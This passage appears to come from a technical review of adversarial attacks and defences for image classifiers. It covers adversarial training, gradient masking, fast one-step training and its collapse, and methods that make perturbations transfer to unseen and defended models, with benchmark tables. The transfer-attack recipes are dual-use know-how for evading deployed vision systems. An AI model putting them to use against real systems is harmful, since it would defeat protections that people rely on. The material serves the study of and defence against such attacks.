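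Later work provides better evidence that adversarial training benefits from larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples learned nothing useful and predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images. Larger networks learned to withstand the attack. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille trained only on adversarial images and increased network depth from 152 to 338 layers. This raised accuracy under their 2,000-step attack by 2.4 points, while the same increase in depth raised the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by only 0.5 points. Robustness was still improving at 638 layers.

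Adversarial training aimed at improving clean accuracy also helped larger networks more. In experiments by Xie, Tan and colleagues, it added at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones.

### What Kurakin and colleagues concluded about security

Kurakin and colleagues recommended adversarial training wherever security matters, as the most protective defence then known. They acknowledged that a white-box attacker could still defeat their model with a multi-step attack. They argued that a black-box attacker would find it harder, because multi-step perturbations transferred less often and their model had learned to resist the one-step perturbations that transferred best. They called this "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks.

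## Gradient masking and Ensemble Adversarial Training

In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues found that Kurakin's adversarially trained Inception v3 was much less robust than expected to perturbations computed on other networks. One-step perturbations from those networks fooled the model more often than one-step perturbations computed on the model itself. Many damaging perturbations still existed nearby, but after adversarial training the model's gradients largely stopped pointing to them, an effect called gradient masking.

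### Two ways to lower the training loss

Ideally, adversarial training would find the most damaging perturbation for each image and adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss there:

minimise E[max J(X + δ, y_true)], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

E is the average over the training images. One-step training replaces this maximum with J(X_one, y_true), the loss on the image that a one-step attack produces. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can bring this substitute close to zero in two very different ways. In the first, no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss, and the network really is robust:

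J(X_one, y_true) ≈ max J(X + δ, y_true) ≈ 0.

In the second, damaging perturbations exist but the one-step attack misses them:

J(X_one, y_true) ≪ max J(X + δ, y_true).

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum. It can arise because the network's parameters determine both how it classifies an altered image and which alteration the attack produces, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

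A made-up example with a single pixel value shows how a gradient can point the wrong way. The value may change by up to 16 steps in either direction, and the loss follows straight lines between these points:

| Change in the pixel value | −16 | −2 | 0 | +1 | +16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4.1 |

At the original value, the loss rises by 0.15 for each unit the value decreases, so a one-step attack changes the value by −16. The loss stops rising after two units and is 0.1 at −16, lower than at the start, whereas a constant slope would have taken it to 2.6. The network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 at −16, so training on this example corrects little. At +16 the probability is below 0.02. A multi-step attack with steps of 1 gets stuck near −2, at the top of the small bump, but one that started from +8 would reach +16.

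Real networks show a similar pattern. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) plots average loss against FGSM perturbation size for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The loss rises steadily for the network trained on PGD examples, but not for the one trained on FGSM examples.

### Evidence from the ImageNet models

The one-step least-likely-class attack reached 19% of the multi-step loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on Kurakin's adversarially trained version. (The paper's phrase "within 19% of the optimum loss" refers to this ratio.) The ratio fell similarly, from 17% to 8%, for an Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02.

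Plots of the adversarially trained Inception v3's loss around individual images showed sharp curvature very close to the image, where the gradient was a poor guide to the loss further away. An almost flat loss around each image would also have weakened the attack, by leaving a gradient close to zero, but the average size of the gradient was 0.17 in this network, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary Inception v3.

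The error rates on transferred perturbations are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on any measure of curvature. At ε = 16, the adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images when the one-step attack used its own gradient, and 36.3% when it used Inception v4's. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including computing a perturbation on another model. If a transferred perturbation causes more errors, the white-box attack was poor and its result overstates the model's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test every defence with both kinds of attack.

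Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained model were also weak against other models. An undefended Inception ResNet v2 misclassified 38.0% of images perturbed using an ordinary Inception v3, but 30.8% of those perturbed using the adversarially trained one. Its error rate on clean images was 19.6%, so the ordinary model's perturbations added about 18 points of error and the adversarially trained model's added about 11. This suggests that Kurakin's model had done more than learn to recognise its training attack, because otherwise the perturbations should have kept their full strength against a network that had never trained on them.

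### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can move away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into a randomised one-step attack, R+FGSM:

X′ = X + α · sign(N(0, I)),

X_adv = X′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(X′, y_true)).

N(0, I) is random noise with an independent, normally distributed entry for each pixel value, so the first line shifts every value up or down by α at random. The second line computes the gradient at the shifted image X′ and uses the rest of the allowed perturbation for an FGSM step. The ImageNet experiments used the least-likely-class version, which lowers the loss for y_LL instead.

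The paper sets α to ε/2, which is 8 intensity levels at ε = 16. A pixel value changes by the full 16 where the random shift and the gradient step have the same sign, and returns to its original value where they have opposite signs. About half of the values therefore don't change, which should make the attack weaker than FGSM. The table gives top-1 error rates on 10,000 test images at ε = 16. The "transferred" column gives the highest error from a one-step attack computed on any of the four other networks in the comparison.

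| Attacked model | One step | One step, transferred | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. A two-step attack, which computes a new gradient for each step, reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient. The random step also made the attack much stronger against the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, but it did not outperform a gradient step there.

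The random step also strengthened attacks on undefended models, which suggests that the loss is generally less smooth close to the training data. The step is less useful for black-box attacks because R+FGSM perturbations transferred less well. For example, perturbations computed on Inception v4 fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 on 31.4% of images with the random step and 36.3% without it.

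Training on R+FGSM did not solve the problem. On MNIST, it produced a network with over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

### Training on other models' perturbations

The degenerate minimum depends on the network's influence over its own training attack. Ensemble Adversarial Training reduces that influence by taking most of the perturbations from other networks, whose parameters stay fixed. Tramèr and colleagues used this procedure:

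1. Choose two or three networks that have already finished ordinary training.
2. For each batch of 16 images, pick a source model at random, either one of the fixed networks or the network in training.
3. Replace half of the batch with one-step least-likely-class examples computed on that source model.
4. Update the parameters of the network in training and leave the fixed networks unchanged.

Tramèr et al. trained two Inception v3 models and one Inception ResNet v2, using fixed models as additional sources of adversarial examples. The first Inception v3 used another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet as sources, and the second used those two and an Inception ResNet v2. The Inception ResNet v2 used an Inception v3 and another Inception ResNet v2.

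The fixed networks' perturbations don't change, so they can be computed once and stored. With two fixed networks, only one batch in three, on average, would then need a new adversarial gradient, so batches would take less computation on average than in ordinary adversarial training. But Tramèr and colleagues kept all the networks in memory and computed the perturbations during training. Training also converged more slowly, and the Inception v3 models needed about 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for Kurakin's model.

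The test attacks came from three undefended networks that had played no part in training: Inception v4 and two ResNets. Five kinds of attack were computed on each network and on all three together, giving 20 transferred attacks.

### A theorem about future attackers

Robustness to attacks from a few fixed networks is of little use unless it extends to attacks from new ones. To support the hope that it does, Tramèr and colleagues adapted a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that are trained on some sources of data and then used on another. They treated each fixed network as a source of altered images for training, and a future black-box attacker as the source of the new data. Informally, a model that is robust to the attacks it trained on also has bounded error under the future attack, if that attack is not "much stronger" on average than the training attacks.

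In the formal version, R_train is the average loss on N altered training images and R_future is the expected loss under the future attack. With high probability, every model in the class under study satisfies

|R_train − R_future| ≤ D + 2C + a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

C measures how flexible the class of models is, and it goes to zero as N grows. D is the average discrepancy between each training attack and the future one. Two models' predictions agree at some rate under a given training attack and at some rate under the future attack. The discrepancy for that training attack is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of models. D is small when the training attacks and the future attack rank models in roughly the same order of robustness.

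Tramèr and colleagues don't calculate the bound for any ImageNet model, so it gives no guaranteed accuracy. For simplicity, the proof also leaves out the clean images and the perturbations computed on the network being trained. The theorem is mainly useful for making explicit the defence's assumption that future attackers will resemble the ones used in training.

### Results on held-out models

The table gives top-1 error rates at ε = 16. The last column is the highest error that any of the 20 transferred attacks caused.

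| Model | Clean images | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
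| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble Adversarial Training reduced the worst black-box error from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception ResNet v2. Beyond the clean error rate, the worst attack added about 19 points for the adversarially trained Inception v3 and 9 points for the version with three fixed sources. For Inception ResNet v2, the added error fell from about 15 points to 7. Clean error rose slightly, by at most 2.2 points. The Inception ResNet v2 model became the basis for many entries in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences.

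FGSM was the strongest transferred attack, and perturbations computed on all three held-out networks together were no more damaging than those computed on one. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker who can query a model that returns probabilities could estimate its gradient and then run R+FGSM.

Ensemble Adversarial Training hardly improved white-box robustness. Under R+FGSM and the iterative least-likely-class attack, the resulting models had error rates similar to those of Kurakin's model, which the iterative attack had fooled almost completely. Tramèr and colleagues regarded black-box security as a more achievable goal for deployed models, and these attacks threaten that security only if their adversarial examples transfer between models.

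They also searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations for each of about 500 correctly classified images. At ε = 10 and 16, they found none for about 80% of the images on Kurakin's model, but 90 or more for most of the others. With Ensemble Adversarial Training, only a small fraction of images had that many. They took this as evidence that the model was more robust. But the search follows the model's gradient, so it can miss perturbations that the gradient does not point towards, and the model's failure against multi-step attacks shows that many remained.

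### Why decoupling mattered more than diversity

The fixed networks make the perturbations more varied and independent of the network being trained. Because that network cannot weaken an attack computed on another network's parameters, it can lower its loss on the resulting images only by classifying them better.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that decoupling brought most of the benefit. Adding the first two fixed networks reduced Inception v3's worst black-box error by 6.8 points, from 40.8% to 34.0%. A third network made the perturbations more varied but reduced the error by only another 0.6 points, within the statistical uncertainty. Adding it also raised the white-box one-step error from 30.0% to 43.3%, because Inception v3 now trained on its own perturbations in a quarter of the batches instead of a third.

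This comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, since the first two networks also added variety. The MNIST experiments come closer because they include models trained with a single fixed network of the same architecture. For one convolutional network, the worst black-box error fell from 10.8% to 6.6% with one fixed source and to 6.5% with three. For another, it fell from 29.3% to 17.2% and then to 14.5%. For a fully connected network, however, it rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one fixed source and fell to 29.8% with three. Decoupling therefore seems to account for most of the gain in the convolutional networks, which more closely resemble ImageNet classifiers.

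The one-step attack also became more effective again, which is what decoupling should achieve. Its loss was 13% of the multi-step attack's on the Inception v3 trained with two fixed sources and 18% on the one trained with three, compared with 7% on Kurakin's model and 19% on an undefended one. A two-step attack was again stronger than R+FGSM on these models. By this measure, Ensemble Adversarial Training removed much of the gradient masking. Less masking does not imply robustness, however, since an undefended network also has informative gradients.

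### A stronger source model

All three held-out networks were undefended, and a defended network later proved to be a stronger source of transferred attacks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained an Inception v3 on multi-step examples with an added loss term, then used it to compute perturbations. A multi-step attack with random target classes, transferred from this model, cut the accuracy of Ensemble Adversarial Training from 66.6% (the 33.4% error in the table above) to 47.1%. Two of the three researchers had also worked on Ensemble Adversarial Training.

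The model's 47.1% accuracy meant an error rate of 52.9%, slightly higher than the 51.2% of an undefended Inception v3 in the original tests. This shows how much the original result depended on the choice of held-out models, but not that the defence had become worthless, because the undefended network did not face the new attack. The new attacker was much stronger than the attackers in training, so the theorem's bound gave only a weak guarantee.

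Kannan and colleagues suggest that the attack worked so well because its source model was trained on multi-step adversarial examples, and that examples generated from such models generally transfer better. Tramèr and colleagues had found that examples generated from models trained on one-step attacks transferred poorly to undefended networks. The two findings are compatible if one-step training masks the source model's gradient and multi-step training keeps it informative.

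Kannan and colleagues also found that, under the strongest white-box attack in their suite, a model trained with Ensemble Adversarial Training had only 1.3% accuracy, no better than Kurakin's model. They concluded that attackers could break ImageNet models trained on one-step attacks in both the white-box and black-box settings, even with Ensemble Adversarial Training, and recommended training on full multi-step attacks.

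### From real robustness to sudden collapse

Tramèr's group measured only fully trained models, so their results don't show when the gradients stopped being useful. Later experiments on CIFAR-10 tracked networks during training. Many of these networks started out robust and then switched abruptly to something very like the degenerate minimum, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at ε = 8. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack was nearly as strong as PGD. Accuracy under PGD then fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

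They measured the change using gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so FGSM's linear approximation was no longer even roughly accurate.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw this happen in a shallow network, with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise, so a tiny random change to the image switched many of the network's units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify responsible filters in deep networks, although He and colleagues later found one.

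### Why a random start helps

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that a modified random start could make one-step training work. R+FGSM shifts every value up or down by the same amount, α. They instead drew each shift uniformly between −ε and ε, took a full-sized gradient step, and clipped the result to the budget. The table shows average accuracy under PGD on MNIST over ten training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

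| Random start | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, as in R+FGSM | ε/2 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| Fixed size, as in R+FGSM | ε | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform | ε/2 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform | ε | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

The large standard deviations in the first two rows mean that robustness under R+FGSM training varied widely between runs. The single MNIST result of 18.0% that Tramèr's group reported is well within that range.

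On ImageNet, the new method trained a ResNet-50 in about 12 hours on four graphics cards. The model kept 43.4% accuracy at ε = 2 and 30.2% at ε = 4 against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The competing "free" adversarial training reached 43.3% and 31.1% but took 52 hours. These budgets are much smaller than the ε = 16 used in the earlier ImageNet experiments, so the results don't contradict the earlier failures.

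Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by making the perturbations more varied. FGSM and R+FGSM change each value by −ε, 0 or +ε, so a network might become robust only to those exact changes. PGD attacks on collapsed networks tended to find perturbations with values in between, which supports this explanation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by running PGD training with every final perturbation pushed to −ε or +ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety of this kind isn't necessary. They argued that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation, because a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. After a uniform start, a gradient step of 1.25ε and clipping, the root mean square change is about 0.89ε, or 7.1 when ε = 8.

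In FGSM training, a slightly smaller step works about as well as a random start, which is good evidence that the length of the perturbation matters more than its randomness. At ε = 8, plain FGSM training with a step of 7 gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for training with the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with a step of 8. All three used early stopping to avoid a collapse.

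It also means the random start only shifts the problem to larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable budget from ε = 6 to ε = 9, but accuracy under PGD was zero at ε = 10.

### Remedies that act on the loss

A more direct remedy is to penalise the network when its gradients change too quickly. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds the penalty

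1 − cos(∇J(X, y), ∇J(X + η, y)),

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. This prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32, but it made FGSM training about three times slower, because the penalty requires differentiating through the gradient itself.

Vivek and Babu used a different warning sign of gradient masking, the gap between a network's logits for one-step and multi-step adversarial versions of the same image. In their FGSM-trained network, this gap was small at first and grew large once masking began. One of their three penalties keeps the gap small. They report robustness comparable to that of multi-step training.

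A more recent approach adjusts the size of the attack step. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network that had trained at ε = 8 and found that its accuracy rose and fell along the FGSM direction. Accuracy was low after a change of 2 steps and high after 6, and this pattern reversed in the opposite direction. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has fitted perturbations of particular sizes and remains vulnerable to sizes in between.

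SORA estimates how much the loss bends over the attack step. If g is the gradient where the step begins and g′ the gradient where it ends, the method computes

sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁.

The dot product in the numerator is the slope at the end of the step, measured in the direction of the attack, and the denominator is the slope at the start. A ratio of 1 means the slope hasn't changed, while a negative ratio means the loss was falling by the end of the step. In the single-pixel example, the ratio is about −0.2. SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio and limits the next step to the smaller of α₀/(1 − v) and a fixed maximum, where α₀ is a base step size. The limit grows when the loss is nearly linear and shrinks when it curves. Each pixel value then gets a random step size between zero and the limit.

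The calculation adds almost no computation, since training already computes g for the attack and can obtain g′ by extending backpropagation one more layer during the parameter update. The cosine between the two gradients also falls shortly before collapse. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented collapse on all the datasets and architectures they tried, using the same settings throughout.

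### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

New remedies are hard to compare because researchers test them on different networks with different training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented over twenty fast methods and ran each three times under the same training conditions. Because the fast methods averaged the network's parameters over time, the fairest comparison is with PGD training that does the same.

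One-step adversarial training can match multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but not reliably. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, PGD training with averaging kept 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best one-step methods reached about 50% in less than half the time. On Tiny ImageNet, the one-step method LIET reached 19.9%, compared with 19.8% for PGD training, again in less than half the time. Other one-step methods were less consistent. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. NuAT reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 10.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

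Researchers still disagree about why the collapse happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it previously used for several classes at once. Like the backdoor account of Zhao and colleagues, this finding describes what the network relies on after the collapse, which could be either a cause or a result of it.

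To find the cause in the training process, Pan saved the network's parameters every 100 batches, together with their running average. Around the collapse, the average stayed robust while the current parameters did not. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level the whole way, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77%. Therefore, no barrier in the training loss separates the robust solution from the masked one. Once the network starts to drift, almost nothing in the loss pulls it back, which helps explain why the same failure keeps returning under new remedies.

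The collapsed network's accuracy rose to 86% even under a three-step PGD attack, but a ten-step attack broke the model. A check with only a few steps can therefore miss the failure.

Pan's method of resetting the parameters to this average reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, matching PGD training. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, compared with half of those without it, but four runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the parameters.

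The benchmark also left out the full ImageNet, where collapse may follow a different pattern. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse there at ε = 2 or 4, even with plain FGSM training. At ε = 6, training with the random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of what they had found on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds because that required too much computation, so the reversal may have been due to chance.

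## Attacks designed to transfer

In early ImageNet experiments, multi-step attacks fooled the source model far more often than FGSM did, but their perturbations usually transferred less well. Most later work treats this as overfitting to the source model. Dong and colleagues compare computing a perturbation to training a model, with the source models as the training data and transfer as performance on new data. If the comparison holds, techniques that help models generalise should also help perturbations transfer.

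### Momentum

The basic iterative method follows only the latest gradient. Dong and colleagues argue that this can trap it in a small region where the source model alone makes mistakes, like the hole Liu's group found in VGG-16's correct region. Their attack keeps a running sum *g* of past gradients and steps in the direction of that sum:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(X_t, y_true) / ‖∇J(X_t, y_true)‖₁,

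X_{t+1} = X_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}).

The sum starts at zero. With T steps, α is ε/T, so ten steps at ε = 16 move each value by 1.6 at a time and cannot exceed the budget. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose influence. At μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method, and at μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Dividing each step's gradient by its L1 norm gives them all the same total size, so a few very large gradients do not dominate the sum.

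Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel value is 3, 2 and −1 over three steps, in some small unit. The basic method raises the value twice and then lowers it. With momentum at μ = 1, the running sums are 3, 5 and 4, so the value rises at all three steps. A brief reversal of the gradient no longer changes the direction of the update, though a lasting one would.

Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2, and transfer peaked near 1. The table gives success rates at ε = 16 for perturbations computed on Inception v3, using 1,000 images that every model classified correctly before the attack. Models labelled "ensemble-trained" were trained with Ensemble Adversarial Training.

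| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception v3, ensemble-trained | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| Basic iterative | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| Momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum roughly doubled the basic method's transfer without lowering its success rate on the source model. It also made successive steps more alike, as intended. Dong and colleagues mention a second possible reason for the gain, which is that momentum produces perturbations with a larger L2 norm inside the same max-norm budget, and larger perturbations transfer better. The norm is larger because a pixel value that moves the same way at every step ends up 16 away from its original value, while one that keeps reversing ends near where it began. The experiments don't distinguish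 between the two explanations.

The same paper changed how an attack combines several source models. Liu's group had averaged the models' probabilities. Dong and colleagues average the logits,

l(X) = w₁l₁(X) + … + w_K l_K(X),

with weights that add up to 1, and then compute a single cross-entropy loss from the result. They attacked three undefended networks together and tested on a fourth. With momentum, averaged logits fooled the fourth network on 69.6–87.9% of images, depending on which one they held out, compared with 67.0–83.3% for averaged probabilities.

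With three source models, even the basic iterative method transferred better than FGSM, at 43.5–72.1% against 35.9–45.7%. This is good evidence that iterative attacks transfer poorly from a single model because they overfit to it, since adding source models, the equivalent of more training data, fixed the problem without momentum.

Dong and colleagues attacked each ensemble-trained model using six source models. Two of the six were also ensemble-trained, which gave the attacker an advantage. With momentum, the attack fooled the two Inception v3 models on 37.6% and 40.3% of images and Inception ResNet v2 on 23.3%. Without momentum, the figures were 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%. In the original tests of Ensemble Adversarial Training, the strongest transferred attack had added only about ten percentage points to the error of either Inception v3 model. The defence thus did worse against black-box attacks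 within a year, before Kannan's group attacked it from a source trained on multi-step examples.

### Varying the input

Showing a network resized or shifted copies of its training images is a standard remedy for overfitting. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied it to attacks. At each step, with probability p, their method enlarges the current image from 299 pixels a side to a random size below 330. It then adds a black border of random position to bring the image to 330 × 330. The attack computes its gradient through this transformation T:

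X_{t+1} = Clip{X_t + α · sign(∇J(T(X_t; p), y_true))}.

The attack computes the gradient on the altered view but adds the perturbation to the original image. The method resembles expectation over transformation, but it draws one random view per step instead of averaging over many. Setting p to 1 means the source model never receives the unaltered image. This improves transfer but weakens the attack on the source model. Xie and colleagues used p = 0.5. They report these success rates at ε = 15 on 5,000 images, again with Inception v3 as the source.

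| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception v3, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Basic iterative | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Diverse inputs | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| Momentum | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| Diverse inputs and momentum | 63.9% | 59.4% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

Diverse inputs alone did worse than FGSM against the ensemble-trained model. Combining them with momentum gave much better transfer than either technique alone, so the two probably fix different problems.

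Dong's translation-invariant attack uses shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, but a convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted image much as it does to the original. The gradient for a shifted copy is therefore roughly the original gradient, shifted by the same amount. Moving all these gradients back into place and averaging them then amounts to blurring a single gradient with a fixed kernel W:

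X_{t+1} = Clip{X_t + α · sign(W ∗ ∇J(X_t, y_true))}.

The asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbours. This makes the perturbation smoother, which helps against some targets but not others. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) added the blur to a momentum attack computed on a ResNet-50. The attack's success rate rose from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a generative model, presumably because smooth patterns are harder to remove as noise. Against Swin, an undefended vision transformer, it fell from 28.1% to 19.0%. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate, so the argument from convolution applies less well to them.

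Later attacks shuffle and rotate blocks of the image, mix in other photographs or imitate a change of viewpoint. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, shift the image's four corners at random, which tilts the picture as if the camera had moved. They average the gradient over 20 such views at each step. Adversarial images made using a ResNet-50 fooled the vision transformer ViT 60.0% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the diverse inputs attack.

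More distortion can make an attack less successful. On ConViT, another transformer, perspective changes with all four corners free had a success rate of 49.3%, compared with only 23.0% for elastic warping, which can bend straight lines. Success also fell when the corners moved too far. Liang and colleagues suggest that a heavily distorted view yields a poor gradient.

### Altering the source model

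An attacker can also change the source model, since it only has to supply useful gradients. The skip gradient method exploits the shortcuts in ResNets. A residual block computes z_{i+1} = z_i + f_i(z_i), so the gradient passes back through it by way of the factor

1 + f_i′(z_i).

The 1 comes from the shortcut and the second term from the block's own layers. The method multiplies the second term by a number γ between 0 and 1. This scales the contribution of a path through the layers of *k* blocks by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.5, a path through the layers of ten blocks contributes about a thousandth of its usual amount. The network's predictions stay the same, but the gradient depends less on long chains of layers specific to this network. Linear backpropagation makes a similar change by ignoring rectified linear units during the backward pass, so that units with zero output still pass on a gradient.

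In tests by Wang and colleagues with a ResNet-50 as the source model, these two methods raised the average success rate from 38.3% with momentum alone to about 46.5%. The distribution-relevant attack (DRA), which retrains the source model, averaged 86.4%. It fine-tunes the model until its gradients match the directions in which an image becomes more or less typical of its class. A perturbation computed on the fine-tuned model should then remove real evidence for the class instead of exploiting features specific to one network.

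Other methods produce several source models from one. Large geometric vicinity (LGV) continues training the model at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting models in turn. "Ghost networks" randomly switch off parts of a single model to imitate a group. Even when built from four networks, ghost networks averaged only 43.9%, compared with 66.8% for averaging the four networks themselves. This is probably because variants of one network are too alike.

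### Targeted transfer

An untargeted perturbation only has to move an image out of the region that a model classifies correctly, and the boundaries of this region are similar across models. A targeted perturbation must also move the image into the region of a chosen class, and the locations of the wrong classes vary much more between models. In Liu's experiments, targeted perturbations made using a single source model almost never produced the target class on another network.

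The first improvements were a different loss and more iterations. Cross-entropy falls when the target's logit rises or when rival classes' logits fall, and the main rivals depend on the source model. The logit attack therefore maximises only the target's logit, over about 300 steps instead of the usual ten. Later methods vary what the source model processes. Clean feature mixup blends the altered image's internal features with those of unrelated photographs, so the evidence for the target must be strong enough to withstand the interference. The Everywhere attack builds evidence for the target in many parts of the image.

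The table shows how often these attacks produced the target class in Wang's tests, with a ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 16. The last row is Learn to Transform (L2T), which searches for a good combination of image transformations at each step. L2T is an untargeted attack, adapted here to aim for a target class.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
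|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 0.2% |

Targeted attacks now often transfer between undefended models, even from a single source model. The review concludes that attacks designed for targeted use generally beat untargeted attacks adapted for it, but its figures for L2T contradict this. The logit attack's 57.2% success rate on its own source model is suspiciously low for 300 white-box steps, so the attack's other results may understate its strength.

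Adversarial training still blocks nearly all of these attacks. One exception in the review is OPS, which randomly varies both the input transformation and the point at which it computes the gradient. It reportedly made the adversarially trained model predict the target class for 45.2% of images, compared with only 19.7% for undefended VGG-16. Adversarially trained models are usually harder to fool than undefended ones, so this result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

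### Transfer rates in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common settings, mostly with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and 1,000 images. These are their untargeted success rates for the attacks above and for MEF, which searches for perturbations that keep the loss high throughout their neighbourhood.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model | DiffPure |
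|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% | 15.8% |
| Basic iterative | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Diverse inputs | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 41.4% | 19.9% |
| MEF | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| DRA | 95.0% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

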